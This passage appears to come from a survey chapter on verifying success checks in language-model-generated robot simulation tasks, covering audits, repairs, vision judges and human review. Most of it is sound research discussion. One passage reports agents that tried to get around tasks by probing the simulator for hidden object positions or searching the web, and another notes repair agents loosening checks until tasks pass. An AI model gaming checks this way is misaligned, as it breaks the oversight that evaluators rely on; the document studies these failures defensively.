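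Suppose the model writes a task to fold a chair but treats the upper end of the hinge's range as folded, when the chair is actually unfolded there. The model starts the scene with the hinge at the lower end, so the chair is already folded, but the check returns false and an idle robot fails. For the finished state, the model sets the hinge to the upper end, where the check returns true and the chair stands firmly. A solver then reaches that state easily. The task passes every test, but the robot learns to unfold the chair instead of folding it.

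Let D′ be the set of runs that fulfil the description as the model understood it. The scene, the finished state and the check all come from that understanding, so the tests compare S with D′. If S = D′ but D′ differs from D, these tests won't find the error, however many are run.

Wang, Ung and colleagues publish figures that show how far apart the two comparisons can be. They switched their whole validation stage off and then on again for a set of 26 tasks:

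| | Validation off | Validation on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose success check was met | 12.0% | 100% |
| Tasks that people judged valid | 96.2% | 100% |
| Match between instruction and check, scored by a language model | 71.1 of 100 | 73.6 of 100 |

Validation took the tasks from mostly broken to all working, but the score for how well the checks matched their instructions rose only 2.5 points, to 73.6. Validating the code as text fixed most of the broken tasks, and alone raised the share of working tasks to 96.2 percent. Adding the finished-state test to the earlier stages raised the match score from 72.3 to 73.0. With 26 tasks, these small changes in the score could easily be noise. The score also comes from a language model, so 73.6 doesn't mean that about a quarter of the checks are wrong. But the score should have risen more if the tests were correcting many misreadings.

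Human raters judged nearly all the tasks valid, though only 12 percent worked. They were rating whether each task seemed valid, which it could even if its code was broken.

The 100 percent figure also calls for some caution. When a task fails validation, the system sends it to a repair agent for up to five rounds, and the agent may move objects, relax geometric constraints or rewrite parts of the success check. Repairing a task until it passes produces a high pass rate even if the repairs loosen the check, as GRS sometimes did with its target areas. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* similarly warns that FATE's repairs can change a task's difficulty or meaning. It recommends testing whether the repaired task keeps its original objective as well as whether it is feasible.

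*HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) describes a framework in which people specify a factory workplace and a task, such as loading totes onto a conveyor, and agents build the simulation. One agent proposes an evaluation that defines a job, such as moving one tote, by the events in the simulator state that mark its start, completion and failure. The proposal also includes metrics and rules for ending the run. After a person confirms it, ordinary software compiles it into code and runs executable checks on it. The agent can use the results to revise its proposal.

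The paper defines this step as E ~ A(T, S) with V(E, S) = 1, where S is the simulated scenario, not the set of accepted runs. The generator A takes the task T and the scenario and produces an evaluation E. The verification V takes the evaluation and the scenario, but not the task. As defined, verification can therefore establish that an evaluation fits the simulation, but whether it fits the task depends on the generator and on the person who confirms the proposal.

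Suppose the agent defines a tote as loaded once it touches the belt. The event refers to objects that exist, the simulator can detect it, and a scripted robot can trigger it. But a tote hanging off the side of the conveyor also touches the belt. The compiled evaluation has no faults that the compiler can report, so its feedback gives the agent no reason to change the definition. To find the error, someone has to compare a recording of a tote properly on the belt with one of a tote hanging over the edge, and notice that the evaluation counts both as complete.

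*HolidayFactory 1.0* examines verification and agreement in meaning separately, and concludes from its experiments that it is hard to ensure that generated evaluations capture the task's requirements. The experiments also revealed limits in the model critics. The framework therefore still requires a person's confirmation. This check doesn't rely only on the model's version of the task, because the person has read the task itself, but reading a definition is a weaker test than watching it fail. For example, a reader could approve "touches the belt" without realizing that a tote hanging off the belt would also pass.

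These mistakes do extra damage in a factory simulation because the scene doesn't reset between jobs. The badly placed tote stays where it is, and the next job starts with the belt partly blocked.

### Staging a run that should fail

Song and colleagues' catalog of defects, which supplied several of the earlier examples, came from an automated audit called SimAudit. It builds the awkward runs on purpose. For each task, the audit goes through four steps:

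1. A language-model agent reads the instruction and writes down what has to be true for the task to count as done. It then reads the code and writes down what the check accepts. Keeping the two descriptions separate makes the agent less likely to take its idea of the task from the check.
2. The agent guesses up to four states on which the check and a sensible person would disagree. For each one it names the responsible line of code and predicts the check's verdict.
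3. The agent writes a short program that produces the state in the unmodified simulator, with the benchmark's own robot motions where possible. The system records what the check returns. If the program didn't produce the intended state, the agent can revise it.
4. The system runs the successful programs again with cameras pointed at the objects. A vision-language model that didn't write the program receives the instruction, the images and the check's value in each image, but not the code, and decides whether the disagreement is real.

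Song and colleagues illustrate the steps with a RoboTwin task in which the robot has to put an object on a stand. The check tests only whether the horizontal distance between the object and the stand is under 3 cm and whether the last command to each gripper was to open. The agent guessed that the check would accept an object held above the stand, one still between closed fingers just after the open command, one set down off-center, and one that had pushed the stand along with it. In another task, the robot has to shake a bottle, but the check accepts a bottle that the robot has lifted 3 cm off the table and never shaken.

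The audit counts a defect only if a robot could cause it. Using a program to place an object in mid-air may reveal what the code computes, but no policy could exploit that state.

This procedure handles the shared misreading better than a finished-state test does, because the agent derives its expectations from the instruction before it describes the code, and the reviewer never sees the code. However, the reviewer does see the check's verdict next to each image, which may sway it. A language model could also misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the model that wrote the check.

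### From 568 guesses to 61 defects

Song and colleagues audited 142 tasks from three benchmarks. The agent made four guesses for each task, 568 in all, and the check returned the predicted verdict in 183 cases. After the visual review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks. Forty were false acceptances and 21 were false rejections.

About two-thirds of the 183 candidates failed at the visual review. The breakdown for RoboTwin shows why:

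| Result of the review on RoboTwin | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Distinct defect | 31 |
| Repeat of a defect already found | 1 |
| The state needs an object to be teleported | 37 |
| The images contradict the claim, or the accepted state is a reasonable success | 19 |
| The images don't show the claimed state | 3 |

An audit that stopped at the third step would have reported 91 problems in RoboTwin, but only 31 were real. In the largest group of rejected candidates, the agent was right about the code but had found a state that no robot could reach. In 19 others, its claim was wrong. For instance, the agent may place a bottle in code and think it is lying down when it is standing, because it has mistaken which axis of the 3D model points up. So an engineer who lets a language model audit a check also has to verify the model's findings. Repairing all 91 reported problems would add dozens of unnecessary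 conditions, some of which would reject good runs.

Two people then examined the 61 defects independently and confirmed every one. They also checked a random sample of 50 rejected candidates and found no real defects. The true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, which would mean perhaps seven missed defects among all the rejected candidates.

The audit could have missed more problems at an earlier stage. In 385 cases the check didn't return the verdict the agent predicted. The agent presumably misjudged the code in some of these cases, but in others its program presumably failed to create the intended state, which is no evidence that the check is right. The agent was also limited to four guesses per task, so it would have missed a fifth problem. The count of 61 is therefore best read as a minimum.

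The three benchmarks went wrong in different directions:

| | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |

Many of RoboCasa365's defects come from shared placement functions. These functions test only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in it, and an upside-down mug under the spout counts as ready for coffee. RoboDojo mostly errs by adding unnecessary requirements. For example, it rejects a digit 8 placed rotated 180 degrees, although the digit looks the same either way up.

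People wrote all of these checks, so the rates may not hold for generated ones. Generated checks could be worse, because nobody has spent months using them, or better in some respects, because a model may write out conditions that a tired programmer skips. Systems like Ha and colleagues' supply a language model with human-written tests for "inside" or "on top of". The shared functions suggest that an error in one such test can spoil every task that uses it, and that auditing the test once can fix them all.

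The method would work on generated tasks with little change. It needs an instruction, the check's code and a simulator, and it uses a scripted expert if one exists. On average, it cost $0.78 in model calls per task and took 18 minutes, well under the hour of training that OMNI-EPIC spends on each task. AnyTask's model rewrites the task description to match the check, so an audit of its tasks would have to start from the original request.

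### What repaired checks change

A defect in a success check does little harm if no policy triggers it, so Song and colleagues repaired the checks and scored the same runs by published robot policies with both the original and repaired versions. They let each run continue after it passed the original check, so that a policy that passed slightly too early could still complete the task.

The two versions disagreed most often about a policy called VPP on RoboDojo, where 10 of 110 verdicts (9.1 percent) changed, all from failure to success. Those runs came from a small, selected sample of 11 tasks with known defects, with ten layouts each. The RoboTwin results are more informative about false acceptances because they cover all 50 of its tasks, including those without defects. Between 3.1 and 5.6 percent of the RoboTwin verdicts changed.

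The first two columns below are Song and colleagues' figures. The last one follows from them, if the repaired check is right:

| Policy | Original success rate | Successes that were false acceptances | Failures that the original check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 3.4% | 35% |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 3.3% | 31% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 5.8% | 11% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 6.2% | 10% |
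| π0.5 | 46.2% | 10.2% | 8% |

The weakest policy has the largest share of wrong runs among its successes, as expected from the arithmetic for training data. But that arithmetic used a constant false acceptance rate, and the rate in the last column varies. The original check accepted about a third of the strongest policies' failures and only 8 percent of the weakest one's. Strong policies probably fail by a small margin, in states that a loose check can't distinguish from success, while a weak policy often doesn't get near the goal. A false acceptance rate measured on clumsy early runs may therefore be too low for the final policy.

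The number of defects of each type was also a poor guide to how many false acceptances they caused. Finding out which defects matter therefore takes runs by real policies as well as an audit of the code. Repairing the checks removed 175 false acceptances on RoboTwin across the five policies. In 92 of them, the check had accepted a press of a bell, an alarm clock or a stapler that the robot hadn't touched. Another 50 were successes that didn't last, such as a phone that tipped over within a second of being placed on its stand, although the audit had found only one defect of that type in the benchmark.

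The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, where errors on a few tasks barely change the average, but a generated check usually controls the data for a single task. On the bell task, LingBot-VA kept all of its successes under the repaired check, X-VLA fell from 95 to 20 percent, and π0.5 lost all of its successes. If the π0.5 runs accepted by the original check had been collected as demonstrations of ringing a bell, the robot would not have touched the bell in any of them.

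### Testing in both directions

A check that rejects everything would pass a test suite made up only of staged failures. In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also test their checks on runs that should pass. They turned videos of real robots into 10,807 simulated tasks. A coding agent watches a video and produces the instruction, the scene, the success check, and a reference program that solves the task. A separate agent then reviews the result.

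The reviewing agent compares the instruction with the check. It thinks of a plausible failure that the check should reject, and a different way to reach the stated goal that the check should accept. If it finds a defect, it repairs the scene, the reference program or the check, and reruns the case that exposed the defect. It then repeats the reference run to make sure the repair hasn't broken it.

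The video gives this review a record of the task made before any model described it, which most generated tasks lack. If the building agent mistakes folding for unfolding, the reviewer can see in the video which way the chair moved. The video can therefore expose a reversed goal, which tests with an idle robot, a finished state or a successful solver would all miss. But a video of someone placing a cup on a shelf doesn't show whether the cup had to be upright or just happened to be.

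Ten human experts repeated the work for 500 tasks reserved as a benchmark. Using the video, the instruction, a replay and the check's code, they had to confirm that each check rejects typical failures and accepts valid alternatives. They sent faulty tasks back and dropped the ones that nobody could fix, so all 500 remaining tasks passed. Because of this selection, the result can't show how many checks were wrong when the agents had finished with them, which is what matters for the 10,307 training tasks that the experts didn't review.

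These checks are more detailed than the one-line distance tests in OMNI-EPIC. Among the 357 benchmark tasks whose checks list their conditions by name, the median number of conditions is six. These conditions typically cover whether the robot acted on the object, where the object ended up, and whether it came to rest after the robot let go.

Liu and colleagues also hide the check from the agents that attempt the tasks, as does *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), a smaller collection with 175 training tasks and 25 test tasks. Weaker models tried to get around the task in 304 of their attempts (11.4 percent), for example by probing the simulator for hidden object positions or searching the web for the task's name. None obtained hidden information, and only 5 of the 304 attempts succeeded. This shows that the check is well hidden, but not that it's correct. A policy in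 reinforcement learning can still learn what the check accepts from thousands of verdicts, without reading the code.

An agent instructed to pass without doing the task would make a more demanding test, since it would search for false acceptances directly. Its successes would need to be sorted by cause. If the agent presses an object through a solid wall, the fault is in the physics. If the object starts out in its target, the fault is in the scene, and if the agent can read hidden positions, the fault is in the interface. The check is at fault when the run was physically sound, the agent used only what it was allowed to use, and the code still counted an unfinished task as done. Counting every such success as a failure of the check would exaggerate how often checks are wrong and lead to bad repairs. For example, an extra condition in the check can block one route through the wall, but objects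 could still pass through it in every other task in that simulator. It is still sensible for tests of the check to cover some physics faults, and the reviewing agent in RoboUniverse-10K tests whether objects that pass through each other or jump from place to place can cause a false acceptance.

### Repairs that go too far

When an audit finds a false acceptance, Song and colleagues repair the check in a set order. They first replace any indirect signal with a physical measurement, such as the force between the fingers and the object. Then they add the conditions that the instruction requires and remove those it doesn't mention. Last, they require success to persist for one second. They change a threshold only if the threshold itself is the defect.

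The states that had exposed the 61 defects became a permanent test suite, and the repaired checks had to classify each state correctly. The checks also had to keep accepting the scripted experts, and they accepted 1,233 expert episodes.

The second test is less reassuring than its large number of episodes suggests. Song and colleagues criticize the original checks because people had validated them on scripted experts, which always do the task in the same way. A repaired check could accept all 1,233 episodes and still reject every other good method. The 21 corrected false rejections offer some protection, because they are valid runs that differ from the expert's, but they cover only mistakes that the old checks made. To find new ones, a person would have to watch the runs that changed from success to failure. The 50 successes that didn't last deserve particular attention, because the earlier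 study of RoboTwin's physics shows that the simulator can eject an object that the robot placed correctly.

A RoboUniverse-10K task in which the robot puts a lid on a container shows how much can depend on a tolerance. The check allows the lid to be up to 2 mm off-center and tilted by up to 4 degrees. GPT-6.2 Astra left it 6 mm off-center with a tilt of 5.6 degrees and failed, although the result looks almost the same as a success in the camera image. The check is right if the lid has a rim that must slot into place, but if the lid simply rests on top, many people would say the robot had done the job. Roughly 80 percent of the strongest models' failures in that benchmark happened after they had made contact with the object, many of them through small errors in the final position, so the tolerances decide a good part of the score.

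The rule about coming to rest could also have caused false rejections. The simulation stops as soon as an agent declares that it has finished, so an agent that lets go and immediately ends the attempt may fail even though the object would have come to rest a moment later. Liu and colleagues explain this in the instructions that every agent receives, which is a simple way to keep the strict condition from surprising them.

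How much over-tightening is tolerable depends on the use. In the earlier example, a robot succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, and the check accepts 95 percent of the good runs and 10 percent of the bad ones, so two-thirds of the saved runs are wrong. Suppose a clumsy repair makes the check accept only 1 percent of the bad runs but also only 60 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the system then saves 300 good runs and 95 bad ones, and the wrong share falls to 24 percent. Collecting 500 good runs takes about 16,700 attempts instead of 10,500, which is a good trade for training data.

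Rejecting some correct runs stops being a good trade-off when those runs have something in common. If the new condition excludes every run in which the robot grasps a mug by the rim, the policy will never learn that grasp, however many attempts the system makes. Over-tightening the check is also a worse trade-off in an archive like OMNI-EPIC's, where one false rejection discards a whole policy.

Repairs need fixed requirements, whichever way they err. In the kitchen system of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, each family of tasks has one list of requirements that repairs may not change and another of things that may vary. If a cup doesn't fit in the sink, the agent may choose another cup or another kitchen, but it may not change the destination. Each test returns pass, fail or unknown, and a task with an unknown result stays pending. The tests still have gaps. For moving an object from the counter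 to the sink, they confirm little more than that the task is the right one and that its parts refer to the right object and sink. The system also takes its success conditions from RoboCasa's existing tasks, so any loose placement test in those tasks carries over to every variation built on them.

A fixed list of requirements would help most in systems that let a model edit any of the generated code, as the RAI Institute describes for AnyTask. If the system also stored staged runs, as Song and colleagues do, it could reject an edit that reopens a previously closed gap in the check, even if the edit makes every other test pass.

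## Judges that do not share the check's code

Staged runs protect a success check only against gaps that somebody has already found. A vision judge, which uses images instead of the simulator state, can reject a run for reasons that nobody wrote into the code. In the tray example, a camera beside the platform would show the red box lying on the floor, which the check misses because its code ignores height. A system can save only the runs that both the check and the judge accept.

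### When a second judge helps

Suppose the check accepts 10 percent of failed runs and the vision judge accepts 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent of failed runs. If the judge accepts every failed run that the check accepts, adding the judge leaves that rate at 10 percent.

Together, the check and the judge accept wrong behavior at a rate of f × g, where f is the check's false acceptance rate and g is the share of the check's false acceptances that the judge also accepts. If their errors are independent, g equals the judge's overall false acceptance rate of 20 percent. Otherwise g can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so a judge's published accuracy doesn't show how well it will work behind a particular check. Measuring g requires runs that the check accepted and a person rejected. AnyTask compares the two kinds of verdict, but the result is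 unpublished.

The judge also rejects some good runs. The table below is for the earlier task, where the robot succeeds in 5 percent of 10,000 attempts, and for a judge assumed to accept 80 percent of the good runs.

| | Right runs saved | Wrong runs saved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 475 | 950 | 67% |
| With a judge whose errors are independent | 380 | 190 | 33% |
| With a judge that accepts all the same failures | 380 | 950 | 71% |

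In the last row, the judge makes the data slightly worse because it removes good runs and no bad ones. A second judge lowers the wrong share only if it rejects a larger share of the bad runs that the check accepts than of the good ones.

The judge and the check are likely to make the same errors when they lack the same information. From a camera directly above the tray, a box held 20 cm up looks much like a box in the tray, because the image doesn't show height, which the code also ignores. A side camera would show it. RoboTwin's check for pressing a bell could count a contact when the gripper was up to 2 cm away, and in a wide shot a gap of that size covers only a few pixels. A vague task description can also mislead both. If it doesn't say how far a drawer must open, the model that wrote the check and the model that judges the images may choose the same wrong distance.

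A judge also becomes less independent if its prompt includes the check's verdict, as the reviewer's did in Song and colleagues' audit. Li and colleagues cite a test in which vision models judged clips of a robot losing progress. The models abandoned a correct verdict 10 to 35 percentage points more often when the prompt included a log line that described the robot as making progress than when it included a neutral line. A warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect, but leaving the verdict out of the prompt is simpler.

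### What GPT-4V overturned

In *Agentic Skill Discovery*, Zhao, Weber and Wermter (2024) used a vision judge after generated checks and also examined the results by hand, which makes it possible to estimate g. GPT-3.5 proposes tasks for a simulated arm at a table with two cubes, a plate and a drawer. In each round it writes three success checks for a task and three reward functions for each check. The system trains policies with these rewards and searches for better rewards over three generations, always keeping the one whose policy passes the check most often. GPT-4V then examines key frames from a video of each policy that the check accepted, and the policy enters the skill library only if GPT-4V accepts it too.

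These totals come from adding up the published results for 21 tasks. The seven gripper tasks only require the robot to move its gripper to some position, such as above a cube.

| | Accepted by the check | Of those, wrong | Also accepted by GPT-4V | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven gripper tasks | 98 | 3 | 81 | 1 |
| Other 14 tasks | 122 | 100 | 30 | 8 |
| Total | 220 | 103 | 111 | 9 |

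GPT-4V rejected 109 of the 220 policies that the check had accepted, and people agreed with 94 of those rejections. It accepted 9 of the 103 wrong policies, so g was about 9 percent. The share of accepted policies that were wrong fell from 47 to 8 percent.

Nearly all the benefit came from the 14 harder tasks, where more than four-fifths of the policies that passed the check were wrong. On the gripper tasks the check was already reliable, and GPT-4V rejected 15 good policies while catching 2 bad ones. A system could save money and keep more good data by using the judge only where the check is doubtful, though it would first need a way to identify those tasks.

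These results may overstate what a judge can do from images alone. GPT-4V's prompt also included simulator readings for the key frames, so it didn't have to estimate every position from the images. The wrong policies were also clustered by task. For the task of pushing the two cubes close to each other, GPT-4V overturned the check's result for 31 of 33 policies, probably because the check was faulty and kept accepting the same obvious failure.

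The judge examines only policies that pass the check, so it can't recover a good policy that the check rejects. Zhao and colleagues chose this arrangement because rejected policies are much more common and assessing them all would be expensive. They also argue that a missing skill does less harm than a false one. The judge doesn't correct the check either, and the check still determines which reward is kept in each generation. If the check is bad enough, the roughly six hours of training per task can go to policies that GPT-4V then rejects.

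The table leaves out one task, closing a drawer that started closed. The check and GPT-4V both accepted three policies for this task. The drawer is shut in the last image and in the final simulator state, so a judge can notice the problem only by comparing the end with the beginning. Running the check on a robot that stays still after a reset would have exposed the problem without any judge.

### How often vision judges are wrong

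Other measurements are less encouraging. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025) includes a vision model, called the observer, that diagnoses why a generated robot program failed. Its developers tested the observer on 130 recorded attempts, each with an instruction, a series of images and the program's code:

| | Observer accepted | Observer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 29 successful attempts | 16 | 13 |
| 101 failed attempts | 61 | 40 |

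The observer's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted attempts that were successful (21 percent) with the share of successful attempts that were accepted (55 percent), was 0.302. The observer was too quick to accept failures. The paper counts 40 failed attempts as correctly identified, so the other 61 must be failures that the observer judged successful. Li and colleagues read the figures the same way, although the paper's commentary describes the observer as too quick to report errors.

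The observer therefore accepted a larger share of the failures (60 percent) than of the successes. If it judged the runs that passed the check in the first table, the share of accepted runs that were wrong would rise from 67 to 69 percent, even if its errors were independent of the check's. It missed misaligned stacks and shoes that pointed the wrong way, and sometimes described a correct outcome that hadn't happened. RoboTwin 2.0 calls the observer only after a program has failed, so these errors waste repair attempts but don't put bad runs in the data.

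The observer was one model from early 2025. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which were recorded on real robots. It scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes the judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, but no judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact.

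A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 can still be useful. If its errors are evenly divided, it accepts 77 percent of good runs and 23 percent of bad ones. Applied after the same check, and with errors independent of the check's, it would cut the share of accepted runs that are wrong from 67 to 37 percent. A judge at 0.60 would cut that share only to 57 percent. The panel also left out the largest models of 2026, which may do better.

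The errors probably aren't evenly divided, though. Navasardyan and colleagues read one strong model's reasoning and found that it often included a reason for doubt but still concluded that the task had succeeded. In one case, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, and the reasoning mentioned the question of whether it was inside but never resolved it. This was an informal reading of a small share of the errors, but the pattern fits a result that Li and colleagues cite from a system called Thea, whose judge was correct at 93 percent of 90 checkpoints and made only false acceptances at the rest.

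FailBench can also underestimate a judge. In its two simulated sources, the labels originally came from the benchmark's success check. If that check accepted a bad run and the vision judge rejected it, the judge's correct answer was scored as wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of all attempts and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels, but such errors may remain in the rest.

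Only one of these studies used tasks that language models had written. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave vision models eight frames from each run and compared their completion scores with people's on ten tasks from RoboGen and GenSim. GPT-4V's scores were close to the human scores, but those of two smaller open models were not. Ten tasks are too few to estimate an error rate. In a separate test of whether scenes matched their descriptions, the models did poorly on GenSim's tasks, which the researchers attribute to the models' unfamiliarity with images taken from above.

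A vision judge would be most valuable for tasks like RoboGen's folding chair, where the code rewards the wrong goal and every test derived from it passes. *I-FailSense* (2025) tests a similar situation, in which a simulated robot competently performs a task other than the one it was given. GPT-4o performed close to random. A detector trained on such mismatches reached 90 percent accuracy, but it still often accepted runs that didn't match the instruction. In FailBench, a detector from the same project scored 0.50, so its accuracy didn't carry over to other robots and scenes. The mismatches in *I-FailSense* were deliberately subtle, and a judge may more easily tell a folded chair from an unfolded one.

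### More judges or better images

In FailBench, a majority vote of the three strongest vision judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. On contact-rich assembly the vote scored only 0.55. All three judges were wrong on 134 attempts, about 6 percent of the total, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected if their errors had been independent. They all watched the same recordings, and adding another model can't recover a detail that the camera missed.

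Better images helped slightly more. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model look at four frames and the instruction, then mark the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. They gave the judge only that region, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points. Its score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 on one simulated source but fell by 2 points on the other. A system that generates its own tasks can also use its simulator to render close-ups from any angle. For the tray, one view from the side and one from above would show all three coordinates.

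A judge that works well at the start of training may work less well later. Li and colleagues describe a simulated task in which some failed runs left an object hovering at a tray. Researchers adjusted the robot's controller using runs that the simulator had verified, and the controller's success rate rose from 66.8 to 97.0 percent. The same vision judge accepted 31 percent of the hovering failures before the adjustment and 50 percent of those that remained afterward. In more of the remaining failures, the object hung below the tray's rim, and in a separate test the judge accepted 148 of 160 such failures.

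Hovering became much rarer, so fewer bad runs passed the check overall, but g rose. On RoboTwin, f was also higher for the stronger policies, so estimates of both f and g from early runs can be too low.

### Separate roles for the check and the expert

Independence also matters before any run exists. In AnyTask, one model writes the check and then writes the scripted expert to match it, so both can contain the same mistake. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) divides the work between several roles. The system starts from a request for data and one recorded episode of a real robot, and a coding agent rebuilds the task in simulation. It then proceeds as follows:

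1. One role writes the success check, and the system freezes it.
2. Another role writes the expert without seeing the check.
3. The system admits the expert only if it passes from starting positions that it was not developed on.
4. The simulator runs the expert many times, and a video model turns each run into realistic footage.
5. An independent reviewer examines every episode before it enters the dataset.

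Freezing the check prevents repairs that loosen it, like the larger target areas in GRS. Hiding the code prevents the expert's author from aiming at a loose threshold, for example by having the expert set an object down 9 cm from the tray's center because the code allows 10 cm. The new starting positions expose an expert that works only in the layouts it was written for.

None of these steps guarantees that the check is right. Freezing the check also preserves its mistakes, such as a missing condition, and if it rejects good runs, the expert's author has to guess why. If the same language model fills both roles, it may misread the task the same way twice. For example, if it confuses folding a chair with unfolding it, the expert unfolds the chair and the frozen check accepts this from every starting position. If two different models filled the roles and only one made the mistake, the expert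 would fail the check and somebody could investigate. Different models are less likely to share a misreading, but they still can.

In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, admission tests each video episode against its simulated state, because the video model could draw an object in the wrong place. But footage of an unfolding chair can match the simulator perfectly, so the reviewer might catch the unfolding chair only if it also compares the episode with the original request. The recorded episode of the real robot could help if it shows the finished task, much as the source videos do in RoboUniverse-10K.

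Trials on real robots suggest that the system's data is mostly sound, at least for the tasks tested. Li and colleagues report that policies trained on 100 generated episodes per task succeeded in 93 of 100 trials across five two-armed tasks, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human-controlled demonstrations. Preparing a task cost $21 in model calls on average and each further episode cost $0.80, so 100 episodes cost about $100. The trials didn't include a version in which one role did everything, so they don't show how much the separate roles contributed to this success.

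### What people can review

A person can read the description without relying on any model's interpretation, but only if they have time. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator in which a language model writes tasks using a library of success conditions. Automatic checks then test whether the code's syntax is valid, whether the task uses permitted objects, and whether an object that belongs in a container would fit. None of them compares the success conditions with the instruction. People curated by hand the 120 tasks in the benchmark published with the generator, so they had a chance to make that comparison.

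The problems reviewers can find depend on what they look at. In one RoboLab run, the robot dropped a milk jug too early and missed the bin, then put an orange in the bin, and eventually completed the task. The run counts as a success, though whether it should is debatable, because an instruction to put the jug in the bin doesn't mention oranges. A reviewer who only read the instruction and the conditions would probably never think of the orange, and neither would one who watched a scripted expert go straight for the jug. RoboLab automatically records events such as grasping the wrong object, and reviewers could use these records to choose which successful runs to watch.

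Review time depends heavily on how thorough the review is. GenSim's reviewers spent 5 to 17 seconds on each task, and at that speed 120 tasks take at most 35 minutes. If a reviewer spends ten minutes per task reading the check and watching several policies, 120 tasks take 20 hours and 10,000 tasks take nearly 1,700 hours.

People can review a sample of a large collection. If a person watches 100 randomly chosen accepted runs and finds nothing wrong, probably fewer than 3 percent of accepted runs are wrong, since a collection with 3 percent wrong runs would produce a clean sample only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). But a task that supplies 1 percent of the runs has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the sample, so it is better to watch at least one accepted run from every task. One video is enough to expose a check that accepts the opposite of what the description asks. But if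 only a tenth of a task's accepted runs are wrong, a reviewer needs to watch 29 accepted runs from that task for a 95 percent chance of seeing a bad one.

Human reviewers also depend on what the camera shows, as the raters of the Assistax clips did. A reviewer of a bell-ringing task might not notice that the gripper stopped just short of the bell, so they would need to see the measured contact force alongside the video.
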